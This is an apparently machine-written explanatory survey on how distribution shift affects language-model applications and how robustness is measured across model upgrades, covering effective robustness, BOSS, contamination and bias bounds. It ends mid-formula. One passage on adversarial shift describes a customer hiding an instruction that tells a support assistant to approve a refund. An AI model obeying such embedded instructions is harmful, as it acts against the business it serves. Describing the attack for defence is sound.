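# Robustness of large language models to distribution shift, and what applications gain from model upgrades

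## Distribution shift and applications built on language models

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting each piece from the text before it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models and sell access to them through an API, an interface that lets other firms' software send text to the model and get text back. A firm that builds a product this way writes the software around the model and pays the provider to use the model.

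Users of an application built on a language model will eventually send it inputs unlike any its builder tested. This is an example of distribution shift, which occurs when the inputs to a model, or the relation between inputs and correct answers, differ from those in its training or testing. A model is robust to distribution shift if it keeps working despite that difference. Providers often release new models, and a builder can swap one in without changing the rest of the application, but it is not obvious whether the application will gain the new model's robustness.

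Providers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of web pages, books and code. During post-training, the provider trains it further on example conversations, judgements of its answers and tasks with checkable results, so that it follows instructions and the provider's rules. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on data for a narrower use, such as one retailer's support tickets. Application builders sometimes do this themselves.

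### Three ways a distribution can change

Write x for an input and y for the right answer to it. P(x, y) is the probability of meeting that pair in the reference data, and Q(x, y) the probability of meeting it in deployment. In the widest sense, distribution shift just means that P and Q differ. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this definition too broad to be useful, since Q could attach the opposite answer to every input, and the two tasks would then be directly at odds. It helps to split the joint probability,

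P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y),

and to ask which factor has moved.

For example, a retailer's customer-service assistant might sort each message into a category (late parcel, refund, faulty goods) and draft a reply. If its builder tested it on last year's messages, those messages are the reference distribution.

Suppose the retailer launches a phone app, and customers who used to write paragraphs now type "parcel??? 9 days". The mix of inputs has changed, but the right category for any given message has not. This is covariate shift, and deployment data follow Q(x) · P(y | x). One classical correction weights each reference example by Q(x)/P(x), so that examples typical of deployment count for more. It cannot account for deployment inputs that the reference data never contained.

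If the couriers go on strike, complaints about late parcels multiply, though each one reads much like last year's. Only the frequency of the categories has changed. This is label shift, and the new joint distribution is P(x | y) · Q(y). It also affects how ambiguous messages should be classified. If "still waiting" makes up 2% of late-parcel messages and 2% of refund messages, it is equally likely to belong to either category when the two are equally common. Once late-parcel messages are four times as common as refund messages, the odds are four to one that it is about a late parcel. So P(y | x) changes too, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out in its classification of shifts, even though the category definitions stay the same.

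Finally, the retailer cuts its return window from 60 days to 30. A customer asks, "I bought these boots 45 days ago, can I send them back?" The right answer was yes last year but is now no, though the question is the same. This is concept shift, written P(x) · Q(y | x). *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the everyday examples of job titles and diagnostic criteria, which change over time, and American names for soft drinks, which vary by region. Slang also causes concept shift, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes a negative word that speakers adopt as praise.

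Terms for distribution shift are not used consistently across this literature. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "label shift" for a change in the frequency of answers, whereas *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) uses it for what most others call concept shift. Hupkes and colleagues also use "full shift" for inputs and right answers changing together, as when a retailer opens in a country with a different language and different consumer law.

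*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* points out that no system can be robust to arbitrary concept shift, meaning changes in the relation between inputs and answers, because those changes happen outside the learning procedure. More training by a provider would not reveal one retailer's new returns policy, for example, but the missing fact can be put into the input. Hupkes and colleagues use the phrase "it doesn't run", which is negative about software but positive about mascara. Once the input also names the product, the contradiction goes away and at most a covariate shift remains. Similarly, the retailer has to add its 30-day rule to the text that accompanies every message, whichever model it uses.

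### Where shifts come from

The formulas describe what changed but not why. Different causes call for different tests, and researchers have not agreed on how to classify them. In *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) say that the lack of standard definitions makes studies hard to compare. Four kinds of cause are worth distinguishing.

Natural shift comes from changes in the world, such as new product names, new users, or a new region with its own dialect. Sometimes the problem is in the training data. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* describes how crowd workers, when asked to write a sentence contradicting another, often used words like "not" and "never". Models trained on those sentences learned to treat negation as a sign of contradiction, and failed on text without that pattern.

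Some shifts change the wording or format of a request but not its meaning, such as typos, paraphrase, or a question buried in a pasted email thread. People can mostly ignore such changes, but Kumar and Mishra collect work in which they drastically changed language models' answers. These shifts are easier to test than natural ones because a tester can edit existing cases and keep the old right answers, whereas testing natural shift usually requires new data.

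The assistant may also fail on new combinations of familiar parts. For example, it may handle vouchers, gift orders and partial returns well, but still mishandle the partial return of a gift order bought with a voucher. Researchers call the ability to handle such combinations compositional generalisation.

Attackers may also choose inputs because they make the system fail. For example, a customer might hide an instruction in a message telling the assistant to approve a refund. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separates such adversarial changes from natural ones. The distinction matters for measurement because attackers adapt to the model they are attacking. A new model can resist every attack in last year's collection and still fail against the first one designed for it.

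Robustness to one kind of distribution shift is weak evidence of robustness to another. Kumar and Mishra expect some kinds of robustness to reinforce each other and others to conflict, so calling a model "more robust" means little without naming the kind of shift.

### The choice of reference

An input is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the reference distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different one. In older machine learning, researchers could easily check this because they had the training set. A modern language model's pretraining data are vast, and its provider usually keeps them private. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers on generalisation and found many studies that assumed a shift without verifying it, which they label "assumed shift". One of their examples is BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Several of its tasks are meant to measure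 generalisation, but the training data of the models under test are not public.

Benchmark contamination can persist even in public training data. The developers of Olmo 3, a language model whose training data are public, removed benchmark questions from that data in the standard way. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) still reports high rates of duplicates in a search of about 260 GB of the data for text with the same meaning as benchmark questions. Training on such duplicates raised scores on benchmark questions the model had not seen, but generally not on other benchmarks from the same domain, so a model can apparently get better at a particular test without getting much better at the subject.

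Image models offer a parallel. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, had seemed to handle sketches and other renditions well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) repeats the assessment with the web-scale training data reduced to natural photographs. Trained this way, CLIP struggled with renditions as earlier models had, and the paper concludes that web-scale training had created an "illusion" of OOD generalisation.

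Test questions that a model has not seen may still be in distribution. *LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark built to limit leaks of its questions into training data, distinguishes training on the test questions themselves from training on questions of the same type. For example, if a model trained on the 2023 paper of an American mathematics contest is tested on the 2024 paper, the questions are new but come from a very familiar distribution.

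In small-scale experiments, researchers can be certain that inputs are out of distribution (OOD). *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain essentially no typos, then tested it on inputs with measured amounts of typos. Those inputs are OOD relative to the pretraining data, though the set-up is very different from a commercial model. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, statistically estimates how far its images overlap with the training data of open models. It has to argue separately that the images are OOD for closed models.

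That leaves three usable references: the pretraining data, for the few models whose developers publish them; the fine-tuning data, if the builder did the fine-tuning; and the cases on which the builder tested the application, which any builder can use. Whether an input counts as OOD depends on which reference is used. A complaint in Portuguese may be ordinary relative to the pretraining data but entirely new relative to the test cases of an assistant that launched in English. Changing the model also changes the pretraining data, so the same complaint can move from OOD to ID relative to them even if customers' behavior hasn't changed. The application's test cases stay the same, so they are the natural reference for comparing an old model with its successor.

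### What an application consists of

When a customer messages the retailer's assistant, the software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the returns policy, the customer's words and an order record that a retrieval step looked up. It sends this prompt to the provider with a model name and some settings, such as how much the model should reason before answering. The model may reply by requesting a tool, such as a parcel lookup, in which case the software runs the tool and returns the result. The final answer arrives in an agreed format, a parser splits it into a category and a draft, and other code acts on the category. The software that manages the model's context, tools and retries is called the scaffold or, in some sources, the harness. The application is the whole system, including the model.

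Real products have even more parts. *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI's guide to moving existing software onto that model, also lists routers that choose a model for each request, fallbacks, caches, time limits and tests. A model upgrade replaces one of these parts, the model, but it can also change the provider's defaults, so the same request may be handled differently. According to OpenAI, when a request didn't specify a reasoning level, GPT-5.4 commonly did no extra reasoning, while GPT-5.6 does a medium amount. A builder who changes only the model's name may therefore get a slower and more expensive product.

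An application can call a model by the name of a snapshot, which is a fixed version, or by an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* describes aliases that moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release, and recommends specific versions for live products. An application that uses an alias can therefore receive an upgrade even if its builder changes nothing.

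Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* identifies "claude-sonnet-4-6" as a snapshot, although the name has no date and looks like an alias. A snapshot's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Anthropic may still update the safety classifiers and other systems around the model, with small effects on its behaviour. A snapshot is also available only until its retirement, the date after which the provider no longer serves it.

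### The inheritance claim and its rival

The optimistic view of upgrades, or inheritance claim, is that builders get the robustness produced by a provider's training by changing one model identifier, with no engineering of their own. The reasoning is that robustness comes from training, the results of training are in the model, and every message passes through the model.

Providers' documentation suggests that applications can benefit from a newer model with few other changes. OpenAI recommends upgrading to benefit from the latest improvements, and its *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* advises replacing the model name first and then updating only the prompts directly tied to it. Anthropic calls the move from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 "mostly drop-in". Bommasani and colleagues, quoted in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025), warn that a foundation model (a broadly trained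 model that others adapt) passes its defects to everything downstream, which is one reason to think it can pass on improvements too.

The rival view is that behaviour depends on the whole application, so a gain in the model may never reach the user. If the new model understands Portuguese complaints far better than the old one but formats its answers in a way the parser cannot read, the retailer's customers are worse off. Prompts cause subtler problems, because builders tune them to the behaviour of their current model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions and therefore more sensitive to stray or conflicting ones in the files it reads, which can make it stop work early. It is also more likely to ask a question where earlier models would have made an assumption. Either trait could be an improvement in general but a nuisance in an assistant whose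 instructions have accumulated over two years.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more theoretical version of this argument. It counts prompt style and the tool interface among the things that can still change after broad pretraining, and treats the way people and software interact with a model as part of the distribution the model faces. On this account, an old prompt is an input that may be unfamiliar to the new model, so an upgrade can reduce the shift that comes from customers while adding shift that comes from the application itself.

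OpenAI's *Upgrade your API integration* recommends upgrading but also warns that a switch is often not as simple as changing the model's name. Both remarks are advice, not measurements. The warning probably deserves more weight, since OpenAI has a commercial reason to make upgrades sound easy. Anthropic's phrase "mostly drop-in" describes a single small step between closely related models, and even there some requests that used to work now return an error.

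The two views are partly compatible, and most of the disagreement is about how much of the gain carries over to an unchanged application. A controlled comparison can settle that for any one product, and OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 Sol outlines a suitable one. The builder first runs the old model with the old prompt and settings, then runs the new model with the same prompt and the same amount of reasoning. The builder then makes the smallest prompt or software fix that a measured failure calls for, and runs the new model again. The change in results between the first two runs comes from the new model, and any further change comes from the builder's fix. To measure robustness, the comparison also has to include inputs unlike those on which the builder originally tested the product.

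## How robustness to distribution shift is measured

To compare two models, the retailer's builder could grade their answers to last year's messages, which are the reference, and to messages from the new phone app. A model's ID accuracy is the share of last year's messages it handles correctly, and its OOD accuracy is the same share for the app messages. Researchers combine these two numbers in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same upgrade.

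### Four measures from two scores

Write acc_ID(f) and acc_OOD(f) for the two accuracies of a model f. The measures are:

- OOD accuracy: acc_OOD(f), the number of correct OOD answers divided by the number of OOD cases
- robustness gap: acc_ID(f) − acc_OOD(f)
- ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy: acc_OOD(f) / acc_ID(f)
- effective robustness: acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

Here β(x) is the predicted OOD accuracy of a model whose ID accuracy is x. Researchers estimate it by fitting a trend to the scores of many baseline models, which are models with no special training for robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced effective robustness in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* with an example. One model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the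 shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Taori and colleagues wanted a measure that would rate the first model as more robust.

The trend was fitted on a logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer at accuracy x. Plain percentages are awkward here because the same gain in percentage points removes a larger share of the errors near 100%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% cuts them by only 2%.

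Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline trend is logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 1. Subtracting 1 from the logarithm of the odds divides the odds by about 2.72. The retailer's old model gets 80% of last year's messages right, which is odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by 2.72 gives predicted odds of 1.47 to 1, or 59.5%. The new model gets 90% right, which is odds of 9 to 1, so its predicted odds are 3.31 to 1, or 76.8%. Suppose both models score exactly these predicted accuracies on the app messages.

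| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| OOD accuracy | 59.5% | 76.8% |
| Robustness gap | 20.5 points | 13.2 points |
| Ratio | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Effective robustness | 0 | 0 |

OOD accuracy rises by 17.3 points, the gap narrows and the ratio improves. Effective robustness stays at zero because the new model does exactly as well on app messages as expected for a model with 90% ID accuracy. The builder should still upgrade, other things being equal, since app customers now get a right answer about three times in four instead of three in five. A scientist studying the provider's training would conclude that it made the model better in general but gave it no particular protection against this shift.

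A model can also have higher effective robustness but lower OOD accuracy. A third model with 80% ID and 65% OOD accuracy would have an effective robustness of 5.5 points, but it would serve the app's customers worse than the new model does. Taori and colleagues found this in image models trained to resist adversarial changes. These models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of small changes between video frames, but for one common architecture, the training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. They therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the changed model's OOD accuracy minus the original's, and argued that a useful intervention should score above zero on both. Relative robustness is the number a builder needs when upgrading a model, and in the example it is 17.3 points.

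The gap and the ratio are poor guides to which model to choose. A model that guesses at random has no gap and a ratio of 1. On the invented trend, a model with 20% ID accuracy has a gap of about 12 points, and one with 50% has a gap of about 23, so the gap can widen even as a model improves on both tests. The gap does measure how far last year's test overstates performance on the phone app.

Effective robustness is more useful for working out causes. According to *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), it controls for training settings and the number of training examples, so researchers can isolate the effect of where the data came from. For example, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) cites experiments in which models trained on random subsets of the same data differed in accuracy but not in effective robustness. This rules out training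 set size as the reason for CLIP's high effective robustness.

All four measures are averages, so they don't show negative flips, the individual cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

### Where the baseline trend comes from

Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The trend relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy on a shifted test was fitted only to the 78 standard models. One shifted test, ImageNetV2, consists of new photographs collected by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy still fell on it, but the trend explained nearly all the variation between models (r² = 1.00 after rounding). The fit was also close for objects photographed in varied scenes (0.95) and looser for a set of video frames whose categories matched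 ImageNet's poorly (0.83).

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to more than 3,000 models and several other tasks. On one reproduction of a popular image test, the trend explained 99.7% of the variation across 1,060 models, from neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours. On satellite photographs from later years than the training data, it explained 98.4% across 162 models. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same source almost always moved it along the trend line.

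This result is stranger than it may look. Classical theory only limits how far apart ID and OOD accuracy can be, and the limit depends on how different the two distributions are. It predicts nothing as tidy as a line well below equality. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how one could arise. Imagine two classes of input as two round clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, and a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also pushes their centres in a random direction. Then, approximately,

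Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, a close relative of the logit. The random push hardly matters when d is large, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost at right angles to whichever direction the classifier relies on. The error from ignoring it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. So every classifier loses accuracy by the same rule, and their scores fall on a line.

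When models' accuracy under shift is linearly related to their accuracy on the original distribution, developers may also need to label less data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) predicts accuracy under shift from how often pairs of models agree, which can be measured without labels for the new inputs.

### Where the trend fails

The cloud model assumes that the shift is independent of the classifier. An attacker who knows the classifier can choose the direction of the shift, and then models with the same ID accuracy may have very different OOD accuracy. Pretraining on other data can also break the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy, because those data may contain information about the shift. A change in the shape of the clouds can break it too. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to images. The trend explained 44% of the variation between models when the noise was equally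 strong in every direction, and 93% when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images.

Their most worrying exception involves medical images. Models that detected tumours in tissue slides with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at a new hospital, and ID accuracy barely predicted which models would do well there. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found datasets on which models with better ID performance tended to have worse OOD performance, so choosing a model by its ID score would miss the models that perform best OOD. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identified one possible cause: noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are details of the input that have no bearing on the answer.

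The way people collect a test set can also distort the trend. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one model, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that weaker models scored near chance on it, while accuracy rose very steeply among models better than the ResNet-50. A builder could easily introduce the same distortion by assembling a test from the old model's logged failures. The old model would score zero by construction, and almost any successor would look far more robust.

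For language models, the most serious difficulty is probably the choice of ID test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when the ID score was accuracy on ImageNet, and the ImageNet models appeared more robust when it was accuracy on YFCC images. A model tends to do worse on an ID test that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its predicted OOD accuracy and makes its actual OOD accuracy look high by comparison.

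Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID scores at once, fitting a plane instead of a line:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b,

where x and y are the two ID accuracies and the fit supplies the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b. On one shifted test of small images, the apparent effective robustness of ImageNet models fell from 3.9 points to 0.6 under this method. CLIP's advantage over ordinary image models also diminished.

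The remedy requires an in-distribution test that matches each model's training data, which is rarely possible for commercial language models. It also requires scores from dozens of baseline models, but a builder considering an upgrade typically has scores from only two. I don't expect a trustworthy effective robustness figure for most commercial upgrades, and a builder doesn't need one.

### BOSS and the choice of shifted tests

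Most of this work used images. The main early attempt to do the same for language was BOSS, which Yuan, Chen and colleagues assembled because they thought existing tests were too easy (*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, 2023). Its 20 datasets cover five tasks: judging sentiment, detecting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding names in text, and answering questions by picking out a passage. Each task has one ID dataset, on which researchers fine-tune a model, and three OOD datasets.

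Yuan and colleagues selected datasets by three criteria. The ID dataset had to be large and varied. The OOD datasets had to come from different kinds of source and differ from the ID dataset in meaning. To check the difference in meaning, they used a model called SimCSE to convert each text into a list of numbers, then compared the datasets' averages. A builder can measure the distance between old and new user prompts in a similar way. Among the remaining candidates, they preferred the dataset on which a model fine-tuned on the ID data lost the most accuracy.

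For sentiment, the ID dataset was Amazon product reviews. A model fine-tuned on them scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews and 92.7% on film reviews from IMDb, so IMDb would have been a very easy test. The model scored only 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, a set that includes sentences people wrote to fool a model. BOSS includes these last two datasets but not IMDb.

This rule produces demanding tests, but a low score on them is weak evidence of how a typical deployment would go, since Yuan and colleagues chose the datasets partly because models performed worse on them. A large drop can also come from harder questions or differently applied labels. Taori and colleagues had guarded against this by using shifted tests whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed.

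Yuan and colleagues then varied model size, training time, the amount of training data and the number of adjustable parameters, and plotted ID against OOD performance. They found several patterns:

- For sentiment, names and most of the toxicity tests, OOD performance rose in a straight line with ID performance, though more slowly.
- For question answering, it rose slowly up to a turning point and then much faster. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts specific to the ID data and only later learn the task.
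- For sentence inference, it mostly fell and then rose, making a V.
- For toxic comments altered by an automated attack, it fell steadily as ID performance improved.

The V-shaped pattern has the weakest evidence of these. In the example Yuan and colleagues plot, all the OOD accuracies lie between 28% and 38%, and guessing among three answers would give 33%. Still, the variety of patterns is a good reason not to assume that the linear trend found in image classification holds for every language task.

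BOSS also included early general-purpose models, which are now long out of date. GPT-3.5-turbo, given only instructions, scored 85.6% on the Amazon reviews and 74.5% on DynaSent, which was worse than the fine-tuned model on Amazon but 27 points better on DynaSent. The comparison is awkward because the Amazon reviews were the fine-tuned model's training distribution but not a meaningful reference for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the same problem applies to newer models.

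*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether robustness to one shift carries over to another. The study fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, on sentence inference and tested them on seven OOD datasets. One OPT model scored 86.0% on one of these and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. At many points during fine-tuning, the study also measured how far each model's OOD accuracy was above or below the level predicted from its ID accuracy. Beating the prediction on one dataset sometimes went with beating it on another and sometimes with falling short, and the direction for a given pair of datasets depended on the model. If robustness were a single trait, these relations would tend to be positive. The experiments cover only one task and models of up to about 32 billion parameters, but they support testing each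 expected shift separately.

Even within one test, the mix of cases can change which model scores higher. Suppose the retailer's old model gets 90% of late-parcel messages and 70% of refund messages right, and the new one gets 85% of both. With equal numbers of each, the new model scores higher, by 85% to 80%. During the courier strike, when late-parcel messages are four times as common as refund messages, the old model scores higher, by 86% to 85%. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in public tests, where different weightings of the questions shifted scores by as much as 10% and moved models by up to five places in the rankings. They argue that the right weighting depends on the application. The builder should therefore weight test cases by the traffic it expects.

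Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model answers consistently when a customer rewords a question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measured the share of questions on which a model's answer stayed the same after paraphrasing. Accuracy and consistency were negatively correlated (−0.51) among models with up to 15 billion parameters, but positively correlated (0.79) among larger ones. Each data point is one model on one dataset, so differences between datasets may explain part of these correlations. Systems that use tools over many steps need further reliability metrics, such as whether repeated runs succeed.

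### What the text cannot reveal

If the builder has plenty of app messages but no correct answers for them, it can estimate OOD performance by reweighting last year's labeled messages to resemble the app messages, as in the classical correction for covariate shift. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that this corrects only for differences a model can observe in the text.

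Some relevant facts are not in the text. For example, two customers may both write "still waiting", one a day after ordering and the other a month after. Other facts are in the text but are lost when a model converts it into numbers, as sarcasm might be. If app customers differ from last year's customers in such ways, the reweighted estimate will be wrong. Lin and colleagues call this error omitted variable bias.

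Their method starts from an estimate with two ingredients. The first is the set of weights, Q/P, used in the classical correction. The second is a predictor of the model's loss, meaning how wrong its answer will be. The estimate takes the average predicted loss on the new messages, then corrects it using the predictor's weighted mistakes on the old, marked ones. Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because it comes out right if either ingredient is right. But both ingredients see only the model's numerical representation of the text, so Lin and colleagues add a penalty for whatever that representation omits:

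worst-case loss = estimated loss + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

The builder can calculate two of these terms from the data. σ measures how far the predicted loss is from the actual loss, and ν grows as the old messages become less representative of the new ones. The other three terms describe the omitted facts. C_Y is how much those facts would help to predict the loss, C_D is how much they would change the weights, and ρ is how closely those two effects are correlated. If any of these three is zero, the penalty is zero.

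Suppose the estimated error rate on app messages is 20%, σ is 0.3, ν is 1.2 and the product of the three unknown terms is 0.25. The penalty is 0.25 × 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.09, so the worst-case error rate is 29%. The value 0.25 is difficult to choose. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding some known features from the estimate, measuring how much they mattered, and using that as a guide to how much the facts that really are missing could matter.

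Lin and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4.1 with competition mathematics problems. The reference was MATH, a public set that they expected the model to have seen in training, and the shifted tests were altered versions of the same problems. Some alterations kept the reasoning of the original problem and others changed it. The standard estimate was too optimistic in both cases, and more so when the reasoning had changed. The researchers had the right answers, and they increased the assumed strength of the omitted facts until the worst-case figure matched the true result. This shows that omitted facts could account for the error, but not that a builder without the answers would have picked the right strength.

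They also trained models to minimise the worst-case loss. They tested these models on sentences whose writers intended different emotions in training and test, and on hate speech from two social media sites. In both cases, a moderate penalty improved results on the shifted data, but too large a penalty made them worse. The best penalty strength was about 0.8 for the emotion data and 0.06 for the hate speech, so a value that suits one application could be badly wrong for another. The models were simple ones built on word lists and similar features, so the results are only suggestive for large language models.

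Like the classical correction, the bound cannot cover kinds of message absent from the reference data, such as the retailer's first complaint in Portuguese. It also assumes that the right answer stays the same once all the relevant facts are known. The builder may do better by giving the model missing facts, such as the order date, and by marking a few hundred app messages to measure OOD accuracy directly.

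### Test questions in the training data

All the measures so far are reliable only if the model was not trained on the test questions. If some of them leaked into its training data, the direction of the error depends on which test they came from. For example, the old model with 80% ID and 59.5% OOD accuracy might be replaced by a successor that performs no differently for customers. If the successor's training data included a quarter of the OOD test with answers, and it now got all of those questions right, its OOD accuracy would rise to 69.6%, its gap would halve to 10.4 points, and its effective robustness would go from zero to about 10 points. If a quarter of the ID test had leaked instead, its ID accuracy would rise to 85%, its gap would widen to 25.5 points, and its effective robustness would fall to about −8 points.

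The same problem arises when the overlap is less literal, and it affects effective robustness as well as plain OOD accuracy. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* retrained CLIP without sketches and other renditions. In its detailed results, changing the mix of training images considerably altered CLIP's effective robustness on artistic styles but barely changed it on natural photographs.

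Researchers often cannot rule out that a language model's training data included the test data. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its test sets are OOD for the models it examines. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods of detecting leaked test data. Most of the results were inconclusive, though they saw no sign that the models had memorised the tests outright. OLMo2's training data are public, but the team found such a large collection harder to search than they had expected. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that contamination might have inflated the general-purpose models' scores on BOSS. In their view, the only shift anyone could confirm for those models was a shift in time, by testing them on data released after their training data ended.

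Contamination is a particular problem when comparing an old model with its successor, because the successor's training data usually extend to a later date. If a public test appeared between the two cut-off dates, only the successor may have been trained on it, which would inflate the measured gain from upgrading. The retailer's own marked messages are a better test, provided that neither the messages nor the answers have been published or used for training.

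## What pretraining data and scale contribute

Suppose the retailer's assistant misreads complaints in Portuguese, and the next model reads them well. The provider trained the new model on more text and gave it more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. This could have improved the Portuguese answers in three ways:

- **Coverage:** the new pretraining data include more Portuguese complaints, so inputs that are new to the builder are familiar to the model.
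- **Transferable features:** the model learned Portuguese from some texts and complaints from others, and can combine the two even if it rarely saw a Portuguese complaint.
- **Lower error everywhere:** the model got better at all kinds of text, including Portuguese complaints.

Each explanation implies a different result on the next shift. If the gain comes from coverage, the model may do no better on inputs still missing from the provider's data. If it comes from transferable features, the model should also do better on some of those inputs. If the model improved everywhere, the builder could have predicted much of the out-of-distribution gain from the in-distribution gain, and effective robustness would stay near zero.

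Researchers can test whether a robustness gain comes from coverage by removing from the pretraining data everything that resembles the shifted inputs, then retraining the model. If the gain disappears, it came from coverage. Retraining is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from image models and small language models.

### Early evidence from text and images

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared older language systems with BERT, RoBERTa and other early pretrained transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. The study trained or fine-tuned each model on one source of text and tested it on another. On a task of rating how similar two captions were, an older network's correlation with the correct ratings fell from 0.76 to 0.38 on captions from a different source, while RoBERTa's stayed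 at 0.94.

RoBERTa was also much better on the original captions, so its lower error overall could explain part of that result. A fairer comparison uses models with similar ID accuracy. After training on viewers' film reviews, one older network scored 91.3% on reviews of the same kind and BERT scored 91.8%. On short reviews by critics, the older network scored 79.9% and BERT 87.6%. The half-point difference in ID accuracy is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly eight points. Hendrycks and colleagues also rejected the explanation that pretrained models are simply more accurate.

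"Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness" suggests that diverse pretraining data partly explain robustness, since RoBERTa used more data than the larger version of BERT and was more robust. The amount of text alone explained less. BERT's pretraining used about 3 billion tokens (the pieces into which software splits text), while one of the older systems used word representations learned from about 840 billion. Larger versions of BERT didn't have smaller robustness gaps, although they often had higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

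Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models on partly noisy datasets and found that pretrained transformers were less robust than older models. Pretraining can evidently help with a change of source or style, but not with every kind of shift.

Experiments on CLIP, the model trained on captioned web images, came closer to isolating a cause. Typical ImageNet models lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, the reproduction of the original test, while CLIP lost about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* considered five possible reasons: the number of training images, their source, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and CLIP's training objective of matching images to their captions. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images.

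To test the effect of training on captions, the researchers recovered the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with these captions and another on the same photographs with category labels. The two models followed roughly the same trend between ID and OOD accuracy, and both were much less robust than CLIP.

They then tested about 15 million photographs from YFCC, on which CLIP-style training does produce robust models. They pretrained a model on the images alone and fine-tuned it on labels found by searching the captions for category names. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, while a CLIP model trained on the full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, even though the first had barely used the captions.

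Neither changing the prompts nor using CLIP-like objectives on ImageNet made a real difference to robustness, which left the source of the images as the main cause. A more varied source might help through coverage or through better features, and these experiments don't separate the two. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* retrained CLIP without renditions, which gives more direct evidence that coverage mattered for those styles.

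### How loss on one text predicts loss on another

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, ran a similar investigation on language models, using loss instead of accuracy. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30, so lower is better.

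They measured each model's loss on general text, mostly from the web, and its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Plotting one against the other for many checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, gives a loss-to-loss curve. The curves roughly followed

L_test = K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

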